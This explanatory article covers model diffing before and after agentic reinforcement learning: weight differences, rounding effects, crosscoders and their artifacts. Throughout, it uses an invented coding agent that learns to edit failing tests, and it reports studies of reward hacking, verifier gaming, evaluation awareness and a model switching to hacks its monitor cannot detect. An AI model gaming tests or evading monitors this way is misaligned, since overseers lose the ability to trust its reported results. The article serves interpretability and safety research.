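# Model diffing before and after agentic reinforcement learning

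## What does it mean to compare a model before and after agentic training?

Model diffing means comparing two language models, or two checkpoints (saved copies of one model from different points in training), to find how they differ. When one checkpoint comes from before a stage of training and the other from after it, that stage caused the differences. Researchers compare the numbers inside the models, or what the models write and do. Agentic reinforcement learning (agentic RL) is a stage in which a model acts over several steps with tools, such as a search engine or a code editor, and receives a reward based on the outcome. Developers use it to turn a model that answers questions into one that plans trips or repairs software. It can also teach the model habits that nobody intended, which is a good reason to compare the model before and after.

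### Weights, activations and features

A language model is a long calculation that uses billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which change during training but not during ordinary use. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, each of the model's layers computes a list of numbers called an activation, which depends on the text. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers, and each activation passed between them holds 2,048 numbers.

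Activations are hard to interpret directly because a single number in an activation seldom matches a single concept. This is apparently because models represent more concepts than they have numbers for, so they spread each concept over many numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network used to separate these concepts. It learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a direction in the space of activations and is called a feature. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading the passages where it is strongest, so its label is an interpretation and can be wrong. One way to check the label is steering, which means adding the feature's vector to the activations, or subtracting it, and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as the label would lead researchers to expect. A crosscoder is an SAE that learns one dictionary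 for two models at once.

### Where the idea came from

Model diffing is named after the "diff" tool that programmers use to review only the lines an update changed, perhaps 50 out of a million in the illustration from Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026). Most of the current work started with the crosscoder, a method that Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) of Anthropic's interpretability team introduced that October in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. They credit OpenAI's Clarity Team with stating the problem in 2018. People hoped that a diff would be easier than explaining a whole model because later training usually takes far less computing power than the original training and aims at narrower changes, as Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) explain in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. The first results partly supported this hope.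 When Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, only about one feature in a hundred belonged to one version alone, but they could not immediately make sense of most of those features.

### How a model becomes an agent

Training usually runs in a fixed order. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces the base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example responses. Some developers add direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer. Reinforcement learning comes last, and the model learns from its own scored attempts.

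*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 47 days of pretraining, including its extensions, for a 32-billion-parameter model, and about nine days for everything after. That fits the hope that the diff will be small. But the next release, Olmo 3.1, added roughly three more weeks of RL, so the last stage need not stay small.

An episode of agentic RL is a loop of reasoning and tool calls. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models on TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency. The model receives a request with a budget and some preferences. It writes a passage of reasoning and then a tool call, which is a line in a fixed format that requests, for example, a flight search. A program outside the model runs the search and adds the result to the text. The model reads the result and repeats these steps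 until it writes the final itinerary. *ASTRA* (2026) uses much the same loop, with a sandbox that executes each call and an episode that can end when the model stops calling tools. The program that supplies the instructions, tools, memory and loop is called the scaffold, and the full record of an episode is called the trajectory. The successful trajectories that Wu and colleagues collected for SFT averaged 9.2 tool calls and about 10,300 tokens.

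An automatic checker then scores the outcome, and the training program uses the score to update the weights. The program trains only on the tokens that the model wrote, and excludes the search results in the trajectory because the model did not choose them.

### A coding agent that edits the tests

An invented example is a coding agent trained with RL to repair faulty programs. Each task gives it a program with a failing test and tools to read files, edit them and run the tests. The reward is 1 if every test passes at the end and 0 otherwise. Before RL, the agent looks for the fault, tries a repair and often fails. After RL, it opens the test file and changes the expected answer to match what the faulty program produces. The test then passes, but the program is still broken. This is called reward hacking, which means earning reward without accomplishing the intended task.

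GRPO, a common algorithm, can reinforce such a habit. It samples several attempts at the same task and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts edit the test and pass, while the other six try to repair the code and fail. If passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each attempt that edits the test then scores about +1.7, and each failed repair scores about −0.6. In the simplest form of the algorithm, every token gets the score of its whole attempt, so training makes the line that rewrites the test more likely, along with the sensible code-reading that came before it.

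This case is invented, but published work describes similar problems. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports that models trained with RL stopped trying to find the general rule in reasoning puzzles and instead listed the answers case by case, because the checker checked only the answers. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* uses a library of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own weak checker, plus one secure checker. In one of the harder exploits, which closely resembles test editing, the submitted code can alter the inputs from which the checker computes the expected outputs.

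A weight comparison of the coding agent would subtract the earlier checkpoint's weights from the later one's. It would show how much each layer changed, and whether the change was concentrated in a few places or spread thinly across the model. It requires no input text. But the weight differences alone wouldn't show what the changes do, or whether they have anything to do with test files.

In an activation comparison, researchers give both checkpoints the same text, such as the log of a failed test run, and compare the vectors the checkpoints compute for each token. A useful finding would be a feature that becomes active in the later checkpoint just before it opens the test file but stays inactive in the earlier one. The results depend on the text, since the two checkpoints may not differ on a log with no failing test.

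An output comparison examines what the two checkpoints do and ignores their internals. For example, both checkpoints attempt the same few hundred repairs, and someone counts the edits to test files. That is easy for a person who already suspects test editing. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for cases where nobody knows what to count. Two models answer the same 1,000 user prompts, and another language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. Recurring differences are grouped into hypotheses, which are then tested on 500 new prompts. On two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the method found an undocumented rise in the share of answers with tables, from 0.7% to 13.9%. In another pair, one model had a hidden assumption that the user was a woman. Neither this method nor a second one found it,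 because the assumption rarely showed in the answers. An output comparison on easy repairs would similarly miss an agent that edits tests only when an honest repair fails.

Kempf and colleagues also distinguish what a model can do, its capabilities, from how it tends to behave, its dispositions. The coding agent could already edit a test file before RL, and would have done so for anyone who asked. RL changed when it does so unasked, which is a change in disposition. Such a change may be harder to find in the model's internals. A new capability might add a new feature, whereas a new disposition may only need a stronger link between old features, such as one for a failing test and one for editing a file. Lindsey and colleagues found something similar when they compared two versions of Claude 3 Sonnet. A few thousand features were present in both versions, but their directions barely matched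 or even pointed opposite ways. They suspected that the later model was using an old concept in a new way, but did not investigate further.

### Which checkpoint is the "before"?

The obvious comparison is between the base model and the finished agent. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) compares the base Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained with ToolRL, a method that rewards correct tool calls. However, *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) describes ToolRL as starting from instruction-tuned models, which have already learned to follow requests. If that is true of this ToolRL checkpoint, the diff includes the effects of instruction tuning as well as RL, and a feature that separates the two models could come from either.

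SFT can account for a large share of the difference between the original model and the one after RL. On TravelPlanner, the 7-billion-parameter model of Wu and colleagues succeeded on 0.1% of tasks before any of their training, 19.7% after SFT and 62.8% after RL with their best reward for that size, so nearly a third of the total gain came from SFT. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can also hide the direction of RL's effect. On question-answering tasks unrelated to travel, the same three checkpoints averaged 18.1%, 41.9% and 36.7%. The score doubled over the whole of training, even though RL lowered it by about five points.

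A model's dispositions can also rise and fall between training stages. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is in a test. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* measures how often the 32-billion-parameter Think models state this recognition at each stage, on 444 safety prompts. It was rare in the base model, rose with SFT, fell sharply with DPO, and then rose again during RL, by about half on average. Comparing the SFT checkpoint with the final one could show very little change, because the fall during DPO would offset the rise during RL. So the cleanest "before" is the checkpoint from which RL started, which is the SFT checkpoint in many agent pipelines but the DPO checkpoint in Olmo 3 Think.

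Few developers publish that checkpoint, but some do:

- **Agent-STAR**, the series from Wu and colleagues, has SFT and RL checkpoints at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, with no other stage between them. It is probably the cleanest public pair for agentic RL.
- **CWM**, a 32-billion-parameter coding model, is the nearest public match to the coding agent. Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025), in *CWM*, released checkpoints from after mid-training, SFT and RL, and the RL included software engineering over many turns. The model had already seen agent trajectories in mid-training, though, so its "before" is not innocent of tools.
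- **Olmo 3** comes with checkpoints from every stage. In its Instruct models the tool-calling examples belong to SFT, and the RL stage uses chat, mathematics and code, so the last step isolates RL but not agentic RL. Its RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to RL, and for them base against final is the clean comparison.
- **Instella-MoE**, a model built on AMD hardware, also has public checkpoints from each stage, SFT, DPO and RL among them, according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026).

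Comparing checkpoints from just before and just after the last training stage isolates what that stage changed, but not what the model learned earlier. The tool-use runs in *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) are about as controlled as such a comparison gets, since they all start from one SFT checkpoint and differ only in how many unit tests a solution must pass to earn its reward. But the shared checkpoint had learned to use tools by imitating trajectories from earlier rounds of RL. If those trajectories had contained test editing, both the before and after checkpoints would have the habit, and a diff of the final stage would not be expected to reveal it.

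Agents are also harder to compare because two checkpoints given the same task soon receive different text, as each one's actions affect what it reads next. Liu and Qian (2026), in *Reach or Solve?*, measured this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with SFT and RL checkpoints from a pipeline called SkillRL. The RL checkpoint got to within two actions of success in 82.5% of episodes, and the SFT checkpoint in 13.3%. To measure finishing separately, they had both checkpoints continue from identical copies of the states that either one had reached. The RL checkpoint finished 95.7% of them and the SFT checkpoint 56.5%, so RL had improved both reaching these states and finishing from them. For the coding agent, a raw count of edited tests could therefore mislead. The later checkpoint may edit more tests partly because it more often reaches a repair with one test still failing,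 and only a comparison from the same history would show whether this is so.

Two questions remain about the coding agent and real models like it. Does diffing reveal a disposition such as reward hacking if the model could already do everything the hack requires before training? And does diffing miss dispositions that appear only in a scaffold, with a test suite to run and a file to edit, and leave no trace when both checkpoints read ordinary text?

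## What do the changes in the weights show?

Training changes only a model's weights, so comparing the weights before and after training captures its whole effect, including habits that appear only in certain situations, such as when there is a failing test to edit. But for a model the size of Qwen2.5-3B, the comparison produces about three billion small differences. Researchers have to reduce these to a few measures before they can interpret them.

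### Four ways to measure a weight difference

Most weights are in matrices, which are grids of numbers that turn one activation into another. If W₀ is a matrix before training and W₁ is the same matrix after, the weight difference is ΔW = W₁ − W₀. The simplest measure is the share of nonzero entries in ΔW, which is the share of weights that changed.

The other measures use singular values. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces, W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with the strongest first. Each piece measures how far the input points in one direction, v, multiplies the result by the piece's strength, or singular value, σ, and outputs that amount of another direction, u. A 2,048 × 2,048 matrix has up to 2,048 pieces.

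The rank of ΔW is the number of its pieces with strength above zero. If RL had strengthened only one link, such as the one from a failing test to editing a file, ΔW could in principle have rank 1. At the other extreme, an update with no simple structure has full rank.

Rotation and drift compare W₀ with W₁ directly. The strongest pieces of W₀ contribute most of the matrix's output, and their directions span the leading singular subspace. Rotation is the angle between this subspace before and after training, which roughly shows whether the main pieces now respond to different inputs. Drift is the change in the pieces' strengths as a fraction of their original size, a rough measure of whether they respond more or less strongly.

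### How many weights change?

RL seems to leave most weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after RL, counting DPO as a form of RL. About 5 to 30% of the weights had changed, compared with 85 to 94% after SFT. The changes were spread across the layers, with a similar share of weights changed in nearly every matrix. The updates were also close to full rank, with on average more than 99% of the maximum possible rank.

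They then tested whether the unchanged weights mattered. They noted which weights had changed by the end of a run, went back to the start and trained again with all the others frozen. They did this once with DPO and once with PRIME, an RL method they applied to mathematics. The retrained models did slightly better than the originals, averaging 41.9% against 40.3% for DPO and 72.2% against 69.8% for PRIME, so freezing the other weights did not lower their scores. Over 90% of the weights ended at the same value as in the original run, and all of them matched to within 0.0001. That tolerance is generous, since a weight could take a hundred steps of one millionth in the same direction and still be within it.

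Much of the later evidence suggests that RL changes more than a small circuit, and that the rest of the model only appears untouched because of how computers store the weights.

### The effect of rounding

Most models store their weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. If each RL step moves a weight of 0.02 by 0.000001 in the same direction, the stored value changes only when the total passes half that gap, which takes about sixty steps. Until then, a comparison of saved checkpoints shows a difference of exactly zero, even though every step updated the weight.

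Training programs usually keep a second, more precise copy of the weights in a format called float32, where the small steps can add up. Without that copy, rounding would erase each step and the weight would never change.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) measured how weights change in RL runs on mathematics. At each step, training computed a nonzero update for about 99% of the weights, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. Based on the sizes of the weights alone, 95 to 98% would be expected to be unchanged. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in an agentic run on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where an average step changed 99.7% of the float32 values and only 0.7% of the bfloat16 ones.

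These figures are for single steps, and a whole run is a fairer test because small steps accumulate. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that repeating the same training in float32 produced models that performed identically, but without the sparsity. The unchanged weights are also not specific to RL. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) cites ordinary fine-tuning of small language models in which 77 to 98% of the bfloat16 weights never changed.

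So rounding accounts for nearly all of the exact zeros, but RL updates are still small. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that SFT updates were ten to a hundred times larger. Mukherjee and colleagues trace the difference mainly to the training text. Even with SFT, 91% of the weights stayed the same when they trained a model on its own correct answers. When they applied DPO to text unlike the model's own, only about 7% stayed the same. An agent in RL trains on text it has just written, to which it already assigns a high probability, so its weights need little adjustment to make that text more likely.

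The share of weights that changed also depends on how a change is defined. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences below 0.00001, so they missed real changes in very small weights. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a test equivalent to exact comparison and found that RL changed 8 to 64% of the weights. One of their model families includes a checkpoint from just before RL, which lets a diff separate RL's changes from those of SFT. SFT changed 99.4% of the weights of Qwen3-8B-Base, and RL from that SFT checkpoint changed 30.5%.

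### Does RL avoid the main directions?

Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding exaggerates the sparsity, but argue that it hides a real pattern. They compared five RL runs that began from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. In one matrix of a middle layer, 58% of the positions changed by either of two runs were changed by both, compared with 43% expected by chance. The changed positions also formed stripes along rows and columns. They propose that RL keeps each step small, the pretrained model's structure pushes the step away from the model's main directions, and rounding then hides changes too small to store.

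They tested the main directions in two ways. First, they rebuilt each matrix from its strongest pieces and called the largest entries of the result "principal weights". RL changed these less often than expected by chance. Second, they measured how much training rotated the leading subspaces and shifted the singular values in three settings: an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that went through SFT and then RL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model after more than 3,000 RL steps, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained separately with SFT and with RL to similar math scores. RL barely changed either the subspaces or the singular values, while SFT changed both much more.

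The evidence on individual weights is hard to separate from the effects of rounding. A large weight needs a larger update before its stored value changes, and principal weights tend to be large, so training would seem to avoid them even if it had no preference among weights. Small weights would change most easily in every run, which would also create some overlap between the weights that change in different runs. When Zhu and colleagues scrambled the structure of two layers without changing what the model computes, the overlap in those layers fell to chance. But scrambling also changes which positions hold the small weights, so the result fits either rounding or a real preference.

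Rotation and drift don't have this problem, but they have a different one, which Zhu took up in a later paper, *ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026). To first order, only 2,048 of the roughly 4.2 million independent ways to change a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix alter its singular values, so an update in a random direction would put only about 2% of its length into changing them. *ISO* reports a measured share of about 2% for RL and 32% for SFT. It also compares the squared size of the spectrum-changing part of each update with that expected from a random update. The average ratios for different types of matrix ranged from 1.02 to 1.35 for RL and from 89 to 1,364 for SFT.

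The contrast therefore reflects something unusual about SFT rather than a strong tendency of RL to preserve the singular values. An update in a random direction would hardly change them either. RL's small rotation of the leading subspace also needs no special explanation, because RL updates are small and the size of an update limits how far it can rotate that subspace.

The same paper also tested whether the small drift matters. Restoring the original singular values in an RL-trained model, while keeping its new directions, preserved most of its gains. Putting the new singular values into the original model did not produce comparable gains. Drift clearly separates RL from SFT, but it measures changes in the singular values, which contribute less to RL's gains than the directions do.

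### Full rank, but one direction does most of the work

Cai and colleagues' result seems to contradict the finding that ΔW has full rank. They kept only the strongest piece of ΔW in each matrix, scaled it up to the size of the whole update, and added it to the base model. The resulting model reached about 99% of the fully trained model's accuracy on reasoning benchmarks, though part of that 99% was there before RL. Models trained with SFT or distillation (imitating a stronger model's answers) needed many more pieces.

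Both findings can be true, because rank counts every piece above zero, however weak. An update with one strong piece and 2,047 faint ones has full rank, and scattered rounding errors would be enough to produce the faint ones. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (RLVR is RL scored by an automatic checker), Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) plotted the strengths of the pieces and found that one stands out, while the rest decline slowly. The weaker pieces together make up nearly all of the update's total size, which is why the strongest piece has no effect until someone enlarges it.

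"One direction" also means one direction in each matrix. Qwen2.5-3B has seven large matrices in each of its 36 layers, so the same reduction would still leave 252 directions to interpret.

The tail may not be noise, but it is not clear that it preserves abilities such as safety, general knowledge and instruction-following. Ye and colleagues conclude that it does, because most scores for these abilities fell by a few points when they kept only the strongest piece of the RL update in each of five models and enlarged it. On a safety benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B-R1 fell from 77.4 to 73.2. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently the model it started from, scores 78.3 with no RL update, so the loss probably comes from enlarging the strongest piece without the tail to offset it.

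There is also evidence that RL can work when it is restricted to changing the weights in a few directions. In *GeoRA*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained low-rank add-on matrices with about 0.5% as many adjustable numbers as the full model. The resulting models roughly matched full RL training on medical questions (73.7% against 73.3%), coding (79.7% against 79.8%) and mathematics. This is mildly encouraging for model diffing because it means that what a model learns from RL can be compact, even if an ordinary run spreads it out.

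### Do agents look the same?

Most of this evidence comes from RL on mathematics, where the model writes one answer and a checker grades it. Fewer studies have examined the weights of models trained as agents.

*The Path Not Taken* includes six agents, trained for web research, deep search, software engineering, planning, online shopping and the household tasks of ALFWorld. The software agent, VT-SWE-8B, is the closest to the coding agent that edits tests. As in mathematics training, Zhu and colleagues found little rotation, nearly unchanged singular values, and changes concentrated away from the principal weights. They illustrate this with a few example layers. Given the correction in *ISO*, these results mostly show that agentic RL also makes small updates that are not specifically directed at the singular values.

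*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) found larger differences between agents. Training for tool use had changed 46.2% of the weights and training for long-context memory 54.3%, while a coding agent's updates were much sparser. All but 6.3% of the weights that changed in the coding agent had also changed in at least one of the other two. This overlap need not reflect a shared core of agentic skill. Because the other two agents had each changed about half of the model, about three-quarters of the coding agent's changes would overlap with theirs even if the positions were independent. Small weights that change easily in any run would raise the overlap further.

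### Why nobody can read a habit off the weights

Only a weight comparison is certain to include every change that training made to the model's behavior. Two checkpoints with identical weights will behave alike under any given scaffold, apart from the randomness of sampling. So if training taught the coding agent to edit failing tests, the difference in weights contains that habit, even if no researcher ever shows the agent a failing test.

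No known measure of the weight difference can show that an agent learned to edit failing tests. The share of weights changed, rank, rotation and drift describe the size and shape of an update, and an agent that learned to repair code could produce the same values as one that learned to cheat. If Zhu and colleagues are right that the pattern of changed positions depends on the starting model and hardly at all on the training data, the pattern contains little information about what the model learned from that data. It also varies by chance. When Mukherjee and colleagues changed only the random seed, the two runs had about 60% of their changed weights in common.

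Researchers can use the difference in weights without understanding it. They can remove part of it, run the model and see what is lost, as Cai and colleagues did for mathematics. But to find the part responsible for test editing, they would already need to know about test editing. The habit would also have to be in a part they could remove without damaging the agent's honest skills, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure this.

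### GRAFT: sorting the changes during training

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAFT, a method for arranging in advance which weights will hold an unintended behavior. GRAFT builds on gradient routing (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), a technique that controls which weights each piece of training data can change.

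GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two sets of new neurons to every layer, one to keep and one to throw away. A monitor checks each attempt for reward hacking. If it flags the attempt, training updates only the disposable set, at double strength; otherwise, training updates both sets. The model also trains with only the permanent set switched on, ideally on tasks that offer no opportunity to hack. When training ends, the developers delete the disposable set. GRAFT in effect splits the weight difference into two parts during training, so nobody has to separate them afterwards.

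In GRAFT's standard form, the monitor does not affect the reward, which matters because monitors fail to detect some hacks. In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles by returning both a solution and the test that checked it, much like the coding agent. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by deleting the rule that each number may appear only once, or by swapping in an easier puzzle. The monitor could detect only the replaced tests. When Ward and colleagues penalised those, the model stopped replacing tests and instead deleted the rule in about 26% of attempts, so a developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no hacking.

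With GRAFT, the model replaced tests in up to 38% of attempts while both sets were in place. After the disposable set was deleted, hacking of every kind fell almost to zero, and on a version of the puzzles that made cheating impossible, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before RL. This result depended on the sorting, since when both sets learned from every attempt, the model still hacked in about 22% of attempts after one set was deleted.

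This does not show that the disposable set had absorbed the hacks the monitor could not detect, because those hacks never became common. The model was probably already earning its reward by replacing tests. Better evidence comes from a 135-million-parameter model in six toy tasks. In some of them the model used undetectable hacks throughout training, and GRAFT still left less hacking than any other method tested. But the monitor had some effect on the reward there, because the model practised with the permanent set on the same hackable tasks and was penalised for any hack the monitor flagged.

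The agentic test used supervised fine-tuning instead of RL. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on recorded coding trajectories, half of which contained reward hacking, and labelled only a fifth of the hacking ones. They tested it on 99 new tasks of up to 64 turns each. When prompted to cheat, the GRAFT model never did, while the original model cheated on about 30% of tasks and a model trained without sorting cheated on about 80%. Without that prompt, models trained with most methods cheated on less than about 5% of tasks, and the model trained without sorting solved more tasks honestly than the GRAFT model did. Each result comes from a single training run.

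Nobody has yet shown that GRAFT works in agentic RL. Its RL experiments all used single-answer tasks, and their monitors were simple rules with blind spots that the researchers chose. GRAFT often reduces performance somewhat, perhaps because useful skills end up in the disposable set, and it fails if what the model learns from detected hacks has little in common with what it learns from undetected ones. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes a variant that needs no labelled hacks, but it suppressed only about 63% of the hacking. GRAFT also can't show what changed between two finished checkpoints, because the extra neurons have to be present from the start of training.

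## How does a crosscoder separate what training added from what was already there?

Researchers who have two finished checkpoints usually compare activations instead of weights. A crosscoder lets them measure how much each feature in its shared dictionary contributes to each checkpoint. A feature that contributes only to the later checkpoint may be something that training added, or it may be an old concept that the method has mislabelled as new. Much of the research on crosscoders is about telling the two apart.

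### One dictionary for two checkpoints

Researchers run both checkpoints on the same text and record each token's activation at one layer, usually a middle one. The activation is a₀ in the earlier checkpoint and a₁ in the later one.

The crosscoder's encoder reads the pair and gives each feature a single level, f:

f = max(0, p·a₀ + q·a₁ + b)

Here p and q are vectors that belong to the feature, the dot means multiplying each vector's entries by the matching activations and adding up the results, and b is a constant. Most features have a level of zero on any one token.

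The decoder then rebuilds the two activations separately. Each feature has one output vector for the earlier checkpoint, d₀, and another for the later one, d₁. The crosscoder adds up these vectors over all features, in proportion to their levels, plus a constant vector for each checkpoint:

â₀ = Σ f d₀ + c₀

â₁ = Σ f d₁ + c₁

When a feature is active on a token, its activation level is the same for both checkpoints, and only its output vectors can differ.

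Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over many millions of tokens:

L = |a₀ − â₀|² + |a₁ − â₁|² + λ Σ f (|d₀| + |d₁|)

The bars stand for the length, or norm, of a vector. The first two terms measure how badly the crosscoder rebuilds each activation. The last term, weighted by λ, is an L1 sparsity penalty, which discourages the use of many features at once.

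After training, researchers compare the lengths of each feature's two output vectors with the relative norm:

R = ½ (1 + (|d₁| − |d₀|) / max(|d₀|, |d₁|))

R is 1 if the feature contributes only to the later checkpoint, 0 if it contributes only to the earlier one, and ½ if its decoder vectors for the two checkpoints are equally long. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) treats features between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared, and those below 0.1 or above 0.9 as exclusive to one model. At 0.9, the shorter vector is still a fifth as long as the longer one, so a feature classed as exclusive to one model can still contribute to the other.

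The penalty adds the two lengths so that removing a short vector lowers it noticeably. Suppose d₁ has length 1 and d₀ has length 0.1. The sum is 1.1, and removing d₀ lowers it by 0.1. If the penalty instead treated the two vectors as one long vector, the length would be √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005, and removing d₀ would lower it by only about 0.005. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that this alternative produces no exclusive features. With the sum, the features that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model fell into three obvious groups: base only, fine-tuned only and shared. The penalty would produce some of this grouping regardless of the models, because it favors removing short vectors.

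### How an old concept can look new

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the L1 penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive. They call one of them complete shrinkage, and a small calculation shows how it works. Suppose a feature has level 1, the penalty weight λ is 0.2, and the earlier checkpoint holds the concept at strength 0.1. If s is the length of d₀, its part of the loss is

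(0.1 − s)² + 0.2s = 0.01 − 0.2s + s² + 0.2s = 0.01 + s²

Since s cannot be negative, the loss is smallest at s = 0. The crosscoder therefore represents the concept as absent from the earlier checkpoint, even though it is there.

Now suppose the later checkpoint holds the same concept at strength 0.2. The same calculation gives d₁ a length of 0.1, because the penalty shortens it without removing it. The relative norm is exactly 1, so the concept looks new even though training only doubled its strength. The true strengths would have given a relative norm of 0.75, which is outside both the shared and exclusive ranges.

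The other error is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two exclusive features ("latent" is another word for feature). Suppose both checkpoints hold a concept in the same direction at strength 1. One shared feature at level 1 adds λ(1 + 1) to the loss. Two exclusive features, one for each checkpoint, add λ(1 + 0) + λ(0 + 1), which is the same amount. They also reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss does not favor the shared feature.

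Training a crosscoder can favour splitting a concept that both checkpoints share into two features, each exclusive to one checkpoint. If the checkpoints use the concept on partly different text, an accurate description needs three features: one for tokens where both checkpoints have it, one for tokens where only the earlier checkpoint does, and one for tokens where only the later checkpoint does. Two exclusive features achieve the same loss and leave room in the dictionary for another feature.

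Both errors are common. Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Most of the 3,176 features it labelled as exclusive to the chat version showed at least one of the errors. They also found 109 pairs in which a "base-only" and a "chat-only" feature pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.9 (1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle).

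### Checking the labels, or changing the penalty

Latent scaling checks a crosscoder after training. It takes a feature that seems exclusive to the later checkpoint and measures how well the feature explains the earlier checkpoint's actual activations. The measure is the multiplier β₀ that minimises Σ |β₀ f d₁ − a₀|² over many tokens, which has an exact solution:

β₀ = Σ f (d₁·a₀) / (|d₁|² Σ f²)

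The same formula with a₁ gives β₁, and the ratio β₀/β₁ measures how strongly the feature is present in the earlier checkpoint relative to the later one. A truly new feature should score close to 0, and an equally shared one close to 1. In the shrinkage example, d₁ has length 0.1, and the concept has strength 0.1 in the earlier checkpoint and 0.2 in the later one. β₀ is therefore 1 and β₁ is 2, so the ratio is 0.5, which correctly shows that the concept was already there at half strength.

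To tell the two errors apart, Minder and colleagues also calculate the ratio separately on the part of a₀ that the crosscoder rebuilt and the part it missed. With shrinkage, the concept remains in the missed part, while with decoupling, other features have rebuilt it. On 50 million tokens, the supposedly chat-only features had ratios of up to about 0.5 on the missed part, and their ratios on the rebuilt part overlapped substantially with those of ordinary shared features.

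Latent scaling corrects the labels but doesn't change the dictionary, so any duplicate features the crosscoder learned still take up space in it. Choosing the cut-off also takes judgement, because a genuinely new concept can score above zero if it tends to occur alongside an old one with a similar direction.

BatchTopK instead changes the training by removing the L1 penalty and limiting how many features can be active. For a batch of n tokens, it keeps the feature levels f with the n × k largest values of f(|d₀| + |d₁|) and sets the rest to zero. In the Gemma experiment, k was 100. The loss no longer penalizes the length of output vectors, so in the shrinkage example the best length for d₀ is the true one, 0.1. The limit also discourages splitting a concept between two features, because a token on which both checkpoints represent the concept would then use two of the limited places instead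 of one.

Using BatchTopK instead of the L1 penalty removed most of both errors. The BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features had ratios close to zero on the unexplained part, and their ratios on the rebuilt part did not overlap with those of shared features. Minder and colleagues also found that the relative norm now identified the features with the largest effect on the chat model's output, which it had not done with the L1 penalty. Many of these features were easy to interpret. One was active on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on an insult to French people, while another did the reverse.

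The drawback is a bias towards shared features. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so the crosscoder favors it over an exclusive feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. When Minder and colleagues gave each model its own allowance, they got more chat-only features, but the extra ones showed decoupling.

A BatchTopK crosscoder also misses much of the difference between two models. Dumas and colleagues added its reconstruction of the difference between the two Gemma models to the base model's activations, then ran the rest of the chat model on the result. This closed 60% of the gap to the chat model's real output. Adding only the part of the difference that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60%. The two effects overlap, so the percentages don't add up to 100%, but an important behavior could easily be in the unreconstructed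 part, which has no features attached.

### Making room for small differences

Exclusive features are also hard to interpret. In models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that they were active about ten times as often as shared features, and many responded to several unrelated things. Experiments on artificial data suggested that the cause was crowding in the dictionary. The pattern appeared with 700 true concepts and 1,024 features, but not with 450 concepts and 4,096 features. In a crowded dictionary, an exclusive feature reduces the error enough to be learned only if it is active on a lot of text. Real models probably hold far more concepts than any dictionary can represent.

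One crosscoder had about 10,000 of its 250,000 features set aside for content shared by both models. These features had the same output vector for each model and only 10 to 20% of the usual sparsity penalty, so they could absorb most of what the models had in common. Most of the features that remained exclusive to one model then represented a single concept. In a comparison of a base model with a fine-tuned one, many of these exclusive features concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour. That comparison covered all the training after pretraining, so it can't show what RL contributed.

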